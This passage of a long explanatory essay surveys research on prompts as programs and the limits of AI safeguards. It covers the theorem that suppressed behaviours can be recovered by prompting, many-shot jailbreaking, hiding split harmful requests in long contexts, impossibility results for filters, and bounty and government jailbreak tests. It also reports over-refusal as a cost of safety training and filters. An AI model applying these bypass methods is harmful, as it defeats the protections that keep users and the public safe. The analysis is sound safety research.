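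The simple formula overestimated the output length per vector by a factor of about 8 to 20, depending on the model. A refined version reduced this to between 5 and 11 by accounting for the fact that models use only part of the available space and that some tokens are easier to produce than others. That is quite close for a bound that ignores nearly all of a model's weights. But some of the remaining gap could come from the search, since failing to find a soft prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

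Meyer and colleagues also argue that the number of possible outputs is finite even for prompts of unlimited length. This requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the network can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors occur in nearly the same proportions. To test it, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and collapsed past a length that differed between models. This is weaker evidence, because a model that fails to copy a string after one prompt may still write it after a different one.

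These limits mostly concern long texts with little structure. A command that deletes a folder takes only a few tokens, and a theorem that counts possible outputs doesn't establish that any particular harmful output can't be produced.

### When a prefix swamps the query

A longer prefix can hold more information, but it also competes with the query for attention. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if the prefix is long enough compared with the answer, two queries with the same length and last token get practically the same answer, whatever else they contain. They call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon".

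If the weights are fixed and the attention scores have a maximum, a long enough prefix will always outweigh the query. For example, suppose that, at some position, each of a query's 100 tokens has an attention score of 10 and every prefix token has a score of 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the query's total is about 2.2 million. The query still gets 69% of the attention with a prefix of a million tokens, but only 0.2% with a billion. The theorem guarantees that a long enough prefix exists for every transformer of the type it covers, but the length could be well beyond any current context window. The paper's experiments are only small demonstrations.

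Yu and colleagues use a related effect to prove that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of queries and some level of accuracy, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with prefixes of polynomial length. Such prefixes have at most c·ℓᵈ tokens for answers of up to ℓ tokens, with c and d fixed in advance. As the prefix gets longer, the model's outputs for two of the queries become more alike, so it can't answer both correctly with enough confidence.

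Short prefixes have the opposite problem. In a very long answer, the prefix becomes a tiny part of the text, so its influence on the later tokens fades. Yu and colleagues prove that some transformers avoid both problems when the length of the prefix grows in proportion to that of the answer, and they recommend this as a rule of thumb. (They also prove that finding a suitable prefix is NP-hard.)

Their paper also examines when a prefix that works on tested cases will work on new ones. In general, the number of tested cases has to be larger than the length of the prefix. For a prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, their formula requires almost a million cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new cases is within ten percentage points of the rate in the tests. The guarantee holds even for prefixes that a search program has fitted closely to the test cases.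 An ordinary written instruction would probably need far fewer cases.

### Why the Turing-completeness theorem still holds

Of these limits, the counting argument is the easiest to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' proof that their hand-built transformer Γ can run any program in its prompt. The theorem guarantees a finite program for every computable function, but it doesn't limit the program's length. Γ also needs a long prompt to store a million arbitrary answers. It needs a longer one than a commercial model would, because its vocabulary has only 23 tokens and each token carries about 4.5 bits.

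The bound on outputs assumes fixed precision, whereas Γ's precision grows with its text, and so does the number of prompts it can distinguish.

Yu and colleagues' results seem compatible with Γ mainly because Γ isn't the type of transformer their incompleteness theorem covers. The theorem assumes softmax attention with fixed weights, which spreads out as the text grows, while Γ's hardmax attention can select a single token from a text of any length. The theorem also requires the model to output the answer directly, whereas Γ can first write as many intermediate steps as it needs. Yu and colleagues say the results are compatible because Γ is specially constructed, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the theorem also covers specially constructed transformers of the type it defines.

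In Jiang and colleagues' proof for softmax transformers, the factor of log n deals with the same problem. In a text of n tokens, it gives a token with score s a weight proportional to nˢ, which can grow as fast as the number of competing tokens. The looped systems of Schuurmans and colleagues avoid the problem because the input to each call never gets longer.

### How long the effect lasts

A prompt affects the model only while its tokens are part of the input. In a long chat, an instruction from the first message keeps working because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the software drops that message to save space, the instruction no longer affects the model directly, although replies it influenced may still be in the input. The next customer's conversation starts from the same weights, and nothing carries over from the first.

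Describing a prefix as a weight change doesn't alter this. Goldwaser and colleagues had to calculate a new change for every token, and none of these changes remained in the model afterwards.

An engineer with access to the weights can make a prompt's effect last. Dherin and colleagues calculated the weight changes for up to 100 sample queries and fitted one fixed change to all of them. In a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the fixed change approximated the prompt's effect on new queries, and more samples made it more accurate. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to Gemma 3. The resulting model has new weights, so it is no longer the frozen model that received the prompt.

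An outsider can't edit a provider's weights, but may still be able to influence an assistant's later conversations. If the assistant saves notes for those conversations, an instruction that gets into the notes will return in later prompts until someone deletes it.

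## Does safety training put a behaviour out of a prompt's reach?

Safety training changes a model's weights before deployment, mostly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, so that the model refuses certain requests. This can make a behaviour extremely rare, but it may not put the behaviour beyond the reach of every prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a behaviour with any probability, some prompt brings it back, and that prompt can be quite short.

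### A small ill-behaved share

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P gives the probability of each text the model might write without a prompt. It is a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊, and α is the share of P₋. One can think of the components as different parts of the training data, such as abusive forum posts and everything else. Safety training makes α small.

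A prompt changes these shares. By Bayes' rule, after the text s, the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ therefore raises the odds of P₋. Similarly, a newspaper editor may recognise a particular crank within a few sentences, even if he sends only one in a million of the letters, because almost nobody else writes like him.

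The odds rise faster when the components differ more. Wolf and colleagues call P₋ β-distinguishable from P₊ if each new sentence in text sampled from P₋ adds more than β to ln(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) on average. This increase is measured in nats, and a sentence that adds 1 nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

| Sentences in the prompt | Ill-behaved share, starting from one in a million | Ill-behaved share, starting from one in a trillion |
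|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 2 in 100 million |
| 14 | 55% | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 34 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

An attacker needs about 14 sentences for an even chance of producing the behaviour if α is one in a million, and about 28 if α is one in a trillion. Training that makes the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds only about 14 sentences to the prompt. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α because each sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor.

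### The exact bound

The theorem itself is about average behaviour. A function B scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved component must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's expected score for its next sentence is below γ + ε. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 18 sentences for an α of one in a million and 32 for one in a trillion. These are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may work too.

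To prove this, Wolf and colleagues sample text from P₋. On average, such text gains more than β nats per sentence, so at least one text of each length must gain that much. Once P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, the model's expected score is within ε of the ill-behaved component's. They also show that if the gain per sentence doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long samples from P₋ work, so the prompts the theorem describes aren't rare.

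Common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but such a prompt still exists. A protective system prompt is evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh, so the extra text needed is roughly proportional to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals stay in the input and also count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. An operator can also generate n replies and show only the best one. The attack then succeeds only if all n replies come from P₋, but this takes just ln(n)/β more sentences. If β is 1 nat per sentence, an attacker facing the best of a thousand replies needs seven more sentences.

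### Experiments with Llama

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a substitute by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, on statements that expressed the negative side of a trait such as agreeableness. They used the original chat model as the well-behaved component. The two differed by at least 20 nats per sentence, so a typical sentence multiplied the odds by nearly 500 million.

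The researchers then gave the chat model longer and longer prompts sampled from the disagreeable model. They estimated from how the two models' predictions converged that the chat model would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and its replies did turn negative at about that length. The default protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. For comparison, their formula with the measured values guarantees success against a ten-sentence system prompt only if the attacker adds about 20 sentences.

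Distinguishability was about five times lower in a version of the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it back.

The experiments show that the mechanism can occur in a real chat model. But expressing disagreeable attitudes is very mild misbehaviour, and the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. Neither the experiments nor the theorem shows that a short prompt can get a model to write a long and accurate set of dangerous instructions.

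### Is a trained model such a mixture?

For α to be above zero, as the theorem assumes, the model must have a component that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before. The softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities doesn't guarantee such a component. It never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every text keeps some tiny chance, but a model could give a small probability to one bad sentence and then return to normal in the next. If training has that effect, the theorem doesn't apply.

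If such a component exists, making it rare does little to protect against prompts. A million-token window holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. If every sentence contributed 1 nat, a prompt that filled the window could overcome an α of about 1 in 10^21,700.

Each new sentence may add less evidence than the last, though. After ten insults, an eleventh may reveal little more about who is writing. Wolf and colleagues show that the proof still holds if the evidence from the n-th sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1, but the prompt must be longer. With η = ½, total evidence grows like the square root of the length, and reaching even odds would take about 190 sentences for an α of one in a million and 760 for one in a trillion. If η were above 1, total evidence would have a fixed limit, and training could put the behaviour out of reach by making α small enough.

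The assumption about Bayesian updating is the most doubtful. For a true mixture, Bayes' rule follows mathematically. But developers train chat models on conversations, including many in which a hostile user gets a polite refusal. A model that has learned this pattern doesn't have to treat a user's nasty sentences as evidence about how it should continue.

The Llama experiments hint at this. The chat model resisted negative statements separated only by line breaks, which is why it could serve as the well-behaved component. It stopped resisting when the separators were the markers that divide a user's message from the model's reply. Presumably, text that looks like the assistant's own earlier behaviour is much stronger evidence about the assistant than text that looks like a user's rant.

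Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They filled prompts with examples of a behaviour and recorded how the probability of the next example rose. In their formula, each behaviour has a starting share and every example multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as in the mixture above.

The first experiments used small models trained on text from five artificial sources, so the true shares were known. A modest amount of further training on one source mostly changed the starting shares and left the models' knowledge of the other sources intact. Larger models needed more of this training before their shares shifted. Training that rewards a preferred text over a rejected one changed more of what the models knew, and the formula then fit less well.

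Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tuning lowered the starting share of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated share still rose until it levelled off near the top. This would be expected if training makes a behaviour rare without erasing it. However, on seven tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, formulas without a Bayesian basis fit the data about as well as Bayesian ones, so Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models are Bayesian.

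The theorem seems to explain why suppression is fragile more convincingly than it predicts how many sentences an attack will take. It also covers only defences that let the model respond to text with its ordinary probabilities. Wolf and colleagues therefore recommend methods that intervene while the model runs, such as adding vectors to its internal states to steer its behaviour.

### How hard is it to find the prompt?

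The proof gives a way to find such a prompt, by sampling from P₋, but an attacker has no access to P₋. Sampling from a fine-tuned substitute worked for Llama, but an attacker who already has a badly behaved model may have little reason to attack another, unless the target can provide more information or has useful tools. So even if a suitable prompt must exist, it could in principle be too hard to find.

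Yu and colleagues proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case. Their problem takes as input a transformer, a list of queries with the desired answers, an error limit, and a maximum prompt length that is polynomial in the length of the answers. The task is to decide whether a hard prompt of at most that length makes the transformer give those answers within the error limit.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a proposed prompt works is quick, but a method that always decided quickly whether a working prompt exists would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, with conditions such as "A or B or not C" and "not A or C or D".

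The proof turns any 3-SAT puzzle into a prompt search. Yu and colleagues construct a transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each variable and one for each condition. Its attention measures each token's share of the text. A variable counts as true if its token's share of the prompt is large enough and false if the token is almost absent.

The transformer's task is to write the condition tokens in order, and it gives the next one a high probability only if the matching condition holds. In the example above, making A and C true satisfies both conditions, so a prompt with many copies of the tokens for A and C would encode a solution. Apart from a few special cases that are easy to check separately, a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single query with a single desired answer, and even if the software always picks the most probable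 token.

### Why this doesn't protect a particular model

NP-completeness means that no fast method can find working prompts for every possible transformer and task, unless every problem in NP turns out to be easy. The hard cases in the proof come from transformers that Yu and colleagues built to encode puzzles. A commercial model is a single network, and nobody designed it to make its working prompts hard to find. Computers routinely solve large 3-SAT puzzles from chip design, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete. Cryptography relies on problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, and nobody has proved that finding prompts is hard in a comparable way.

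An attacker also has an easier task than the one in the theorem. The theorem requires specific answers within an error limit, but someone who wants a model to stop refusing can accept many wordings of both the prompt and the answer. Yu and colleagues point out that their result about finding the best prompt doesn't extend to methods that find only a locally good one, which include most searches that use the model's weights.

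The theorem may be a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, who can stop after finding one prompt that works. A developer who wants to guarantee that no prompt up to a certain length works has to rule out all of them, and no one knows how to do this efficiently for every network.

Automated search can find prompts that meet demanding targets. For example, it found the system prompt that made Llama 4 apply every rule of a universal Lag system. That search had an advantage because nobody had trained Llama 4 to refuse such rules. But NIST noted that similar methods also work for attackers, even against some closed models.

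Training generally increases programmability, as Lewandowski and colleagues argued, but safety training is meant to lower it for some behaviours while keeping it high for everything else. This is difficult because a model that can interpret many phrasings of a permitted request will also be able to interpret many phrasings of a forbidden one.

### Hundreds of examples

Some attacks hardly require searching for a prompt that works. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described prompts with hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving as the attacker wants, followed by the attacker's real request. Context windows had only recently become long enough for such prompts. The attack worked on the most widely used closed models of the time.

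The effectiveness of many-shot jailbreaking followed a power law. If n is the number of examples in the prompt and p is the probability of the unwanted answer, then −ln p falls roughly as C·n^(−a) + K, where C, a and K depend on the model and the task. If a were ½, K were zero and 25 examples gave the unwanted answer a 1 in 3,000 chance, then 100 examples would raise the chance to about 1 in 55, and 400 would raise it to about 1 in 7. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

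According to Rylan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, fine-tuning models to resist the attack only increased the number of examples it needed and left the scaling law unchanged. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, this would be a smaller α with much the same β. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model was more effective and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Newer models are much better at resisting prompts that contain direct examples of harmful behaviour. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) cites an earlier attack that used ten harmful examples to raise the success rate on Vicuna, an older open model, from 1% to 87%. Harmful examples in the same direct format never succeeded on GPT-5.4. But when the paper's own attack presented the same content as a different kind of task, 58% of attempts succeeded. Training had evidently stopped one kind of prompt from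 producing the behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. The test doesn't show what effect hundreds of direct examples would have on GPT-5.4.

The simple mixture model doesn't easily explain another finding. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) filled the context of Llama models with copies of one set of harmless questions and answers, and this also weakened their refusals. Harmless text shouldn't be evidence for an ill-behaved component. Perhaps the models learned from the examples that the assistant answers every question, or perhaps the length of the prompt alone weakened the effect of their safety training.

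*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt substantially reduced the success of these attacks on both open and closed models. One good example could hardly outweigh hundreds of bad ones if they all counted about equally, so an example's position probably matters a great deal, and the last one may count most.

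### Do longer prompts still weaken refusals?

If length alone weakens refusals, a model should become less safe even when the added text is unrelated to the request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They took 100 harmful requests from a public collection and hid them in the text of old books. They included the full request in some tests and split it in others into fragments that the model had to combine, none of which stated the whole goal. An automated judge scored the replies and counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful goal.

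| Share of safe replies | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Request split into fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

For requests stated in full, length now makes little difference to most models. More than half of the drop at 64,000 tokens comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. These results may make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the collection dates from 2023 and developers could have trained their models on it.

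Splitting the request had a much larger effect than adding text. In a control test with harmless goals, one model that often failed to refuse split requests combined the fragments correctly almost every time. The failures therefore seem to come mainly from models that piece together the goal without identifying it as one they should refuse. Adding text made these failures more common on average, but not for every model. At 64,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next's share of safe replies to split requests rose from 44% to 60%, while the share for the smaller gpt-oss model (about 20 billion weights) fell from 89% to 48%.

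More reasoning helped considerably. With 64,000 tokens of text, the larger gpt-oss model gave safe replies to 12% of the split requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 63% at its highest. The chain of thought lets a model write out the hidden goal, which makes the case closer to an explicit request. But more than a third of the replies were still unsafe at the highest setting, and the extra reasoning takes more computing time.

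Stronger safety training helped too, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained to be safer. On split requests, the share of safe replies rose from 34% to 82% in one and 55% in the other. Both versions refused every request stated in full. In a separate test, they refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

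A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and have a separate classifier check the prompt, but length is a problem for classifiers too. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe texts they caught fell by an average of about 50 percentage points as length increased from 250 to 32,000 tokens.

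## Can a filter tell in advance what a prompt will make a model do?

Developers often put a filter around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. If a prompt can be a program, inspecting it before the model runs is a form of program analysis, and mathematicians proved limits on program analysis long before language models existed.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

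Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

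Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which is easy to check.

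### No perfect filter for the universal transformer

The same limit applies to Γ, the hand-built transformer that can run any program written in its prompt. Γ either finishes with an answer or, as Qiu and colleagues allow, keeps generating tokens forever. Let S be a property that some of these outcomes have and others lack, such as "the answer contains a certain password". Running forever doesn't have this property. (If it does have the property in question, the argument works with the opposite property.)

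We choose an answer y that has S. For any program p and input x, we then write a new program q that runs p on x, discards the result and outputs y. We can mechanically translate q, like every program, into a prompt. Given this prompt, Γ eventually answers y if p stops on x, and never answers otherwise. So the outcome has S exactly when p stops on x.

No single filter can tell in advance what every prompt will make a model do, because such a filter would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Giving the filter Γ's weights or unlimited computing time wouldn't help. Many individual prompts are still easy to judge, such as the six-instruction program that flips a bit.

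### What changes when length has a limit

A deployed model has a fixed context window and an output limit. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023), but acknowledged that it doesn't strictly hold for such bounded systems. If the model always picks the most probable token, a filter can run it until it stops or reaches the limit, then check the text. The question is therefore decidable, but answering it this way takes about as much computation as responding to the prompt.

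An exact answer takes far more computation when the model's output is random. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with more than 5,000 digits. A filter can instead run the model repeatedly to get an estimate, but it needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

For Γ, no general method can predict what every prompt will do much faster than running it. Suppose a program could predict the answer of every t-step computation in far fewer than t steps. A program like D could use it to predict its own answer and then give the opposite one, all within t steps, which is a contradiction. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for ordinary prompts to a trained model, and a quick look is often enough to tell what those prompts will do.

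Rice's theorem also allows filters that err on the side of caution. A filter that rejects every prompt it can't quickly establish is safe will never let a harmful prompt through, but it will refuse some harmless ones. At the extreme, it could accept only prompts from an approved list, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that this makes the model much less useful. Practical filters therefore have to balance missed attacks against false refusals and the amount of computation required.

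### Theorems about filters for language models

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a filter on texts of limited length has to allow every output or none. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, and that the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. They also count a transformed text as forbidden if its recipient can recover a forbidden original from it.

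The theorem holds because the filter lacks information. Similarly, a newspaper censor can't tell whether a notice about a lost umbrella has a second meaning that two readers agreed on beforehand. More computing power wouldn't supply that information, so the theorem applies to filters both weaker and stronger than the model.

However, the theorem's very strict conditions require the filter to consider every possible transformation, including ones that a user could devise only by knowing the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually lack this knowledge and that models don't always follow complicated instructions correctly. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the user's request alongside the output.

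They also argue, independently of this theorem, that a person may be able to assemble something harmful from answers that are each acceptable, so a filter that judges every conversation in isolation can miss it. They recommend treating the whole problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if it runs significantly faster than the model and accepts nearly all innocent prompts. These harmful prompts are also easy to generate.

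The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One candidate is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large primes. The result is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

Someone who knows the two primes can drastically shorten the calculation. Without the primes, the only known method is to do roughly t squarings one after another. The theorem depends on the model having the resources to do this kind of work when the filter doesn't.

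Assuming a weaker filter is reasonable because running a second model of equal size on every request would be expensive. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter trustworthy. They also prove versions of their result for stronger filters. If the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, every prompt filter that runs in polynomial time can fail. An output filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise.

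Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. The theorem, like the existence of Γ, doesn't show that training produces such a model. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have appeared in real systems before, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. It seems safer to conclude only that nobody can promise an external filter that uses little compute and works for every model. Their argument also doesn't rule out filters that read the model's internal states, which some companies now use.

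### How classifiers perform on deployed models

Most filters in current products are classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests or answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Its developers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, and a language model uses those rules to generate training examples. One classifier checks the input, while another scores the output after every token and can stop an answer partway through.

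Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most harmful requests in a subject. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The prototype was the system that withstood the 3,000 hours of testing, so these results don't show that a single filter was both that robust and this practical.

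Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that later tests revealed four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The researchers replaced the input classifier with one that reads the request and the answer together. Attackers found only one universal jailbreak for this design, after 100 hours. The total number of serious weaknesses fell from 13 in 695,000 attack prompts to 2 in 226,000. At the old rate, the shorter test would be expected to find about four, and it would find two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time by chance. The improvement is plausible, but the count alone is weak evidence for it.

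The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues added a screening classifier that used about a third as much compute as the new one. The screening classifier checked all the traffic and passed roughly 10% of exchanges on to the new one. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the new classifier on everything would take.

The final system begins with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal values. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced those values to write its answer. Together, the changes cut computation to one-fortieth of what the classifier that read everything needed. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 exchanges in ten million, and attackers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of attempts. Experts outside the bounty programme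 did find universal jailbreaks for the previous version, which had no probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

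### Paying with false refusals

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with very cautious filters. The cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. For biology, the company blocked almost all queries. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so users still get some help.

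Amazon researchers nevertheless found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, so getting past the filter gave an attacker little that was new.

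Better training can make a filter restrict fewer harmless requests. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same question can come from a drug developer or someone planning an attack. A filter that uses only the text may be unable to tell them apart.

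### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by trying to defeat them. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the time this took varied enormously. Davies (2025) gives a further comparison from the institute's work in *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Decoder reports on the institute's test of GPT-5.5.

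| System and subject | Expert time to a successful attack |
|---|---|
| A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, malicious cyber requests | 6 hours |

OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

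An ordinary attacker could need more or less effort than these times suggest. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer. When it tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI also gave it unusual access, including to prototypes and the internal monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that it could examine others separately. But once someone finds an attack, others can reuse it. The 10-minute attack on biological safeguards used a publicly known weakness. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the need for expert time.

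*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four products and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. A skilled attacker who learns from each attempt might spend much less.

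Filters seem to have made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, the model on its own refused only 59% of requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete product. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. The newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests, which leaves less for the filters to catch.

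More capable models aren't automatically harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's score on science questions and its resistance to attacks. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards. Anyone who runs an open model can switch its filters off.

### Where filters can be relied on

Filters are most useful when an attacker needs many detailed and correct answers, as someone trying to build a weapon would. Each question gives a filter another chance to stop the project and the provider another chance to notice the account. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards can also delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Filters work best in subjects with few legitimate uses, where a broad filter inconveniences fewer people.

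Filters are much less reliable when an attacker needs only one success. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 45 of them has a 90% chance of getting past it at least once. Developers also don't treat current filters as sufficient for every future model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for them, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

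A filter for dangerous subjects also does little against an attack that makes an agent misuse its ordinary powers. A request to forward an invoice contains nothing about weapons or malware, and whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it and where the invoice goes. Preventing this harm requires knowing where the request came from or limiting what the agent may do.

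## Why does programmability become a security problem when a model reads untrusted text?

Universality, a language model's ability to run any program in its prompt, is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a system insecure. An assistant's prompt also contains text from strangers, but these two facts alone don't establish that strangers can program the assistant through prompt injection.

An ordinary processor is universal, and people run strangers' programs on theirs every day. Most web pages include a program that the visitor's browser downloads and runs. The browser confines the program, letting it change its own page but not read the visitor's files. This usually makes the program harmless, so it hardly matters what it can compute.

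A system can also be far too simple to be universal and still carry out commands from the wrong person. A voice assistant with ten fixed commands can't do long division, but if one of the commands orders groceries, a voice on the television might place an order.

The danger depends much more on whose text acts as the program and what the output has the authority to do.

| System | Universal? | Who can steer it | What its output can do |
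|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a web page, confined by the browser | Yes | The page's author | Change that page |
| Γ, the hand-built transformer | Yes | Whoever writes the prompt | Appear on a screen |
| Voice assistant with ten commands | No | Anyone within earshot | Order groceries |
| Email assistant | Makes little difference | Anyone who sends an email | Send mail in the user's name |

### Exploits as programs

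Security researchers thought of malicious input as a kind of program well before chatbots existed. They call the computer that such a program runs on a "weird machine", a term that goes back to a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*

The classic example is the buffer overflow. A program reserves space for, say, 64 characters and copies input into it without checking the length. Near that space, the computer stores the address of the instruction to run when the current routine ends. A longer input can overwrite this address, which lets an attacker choose what the processor runs next, including instructions contained in the same input.

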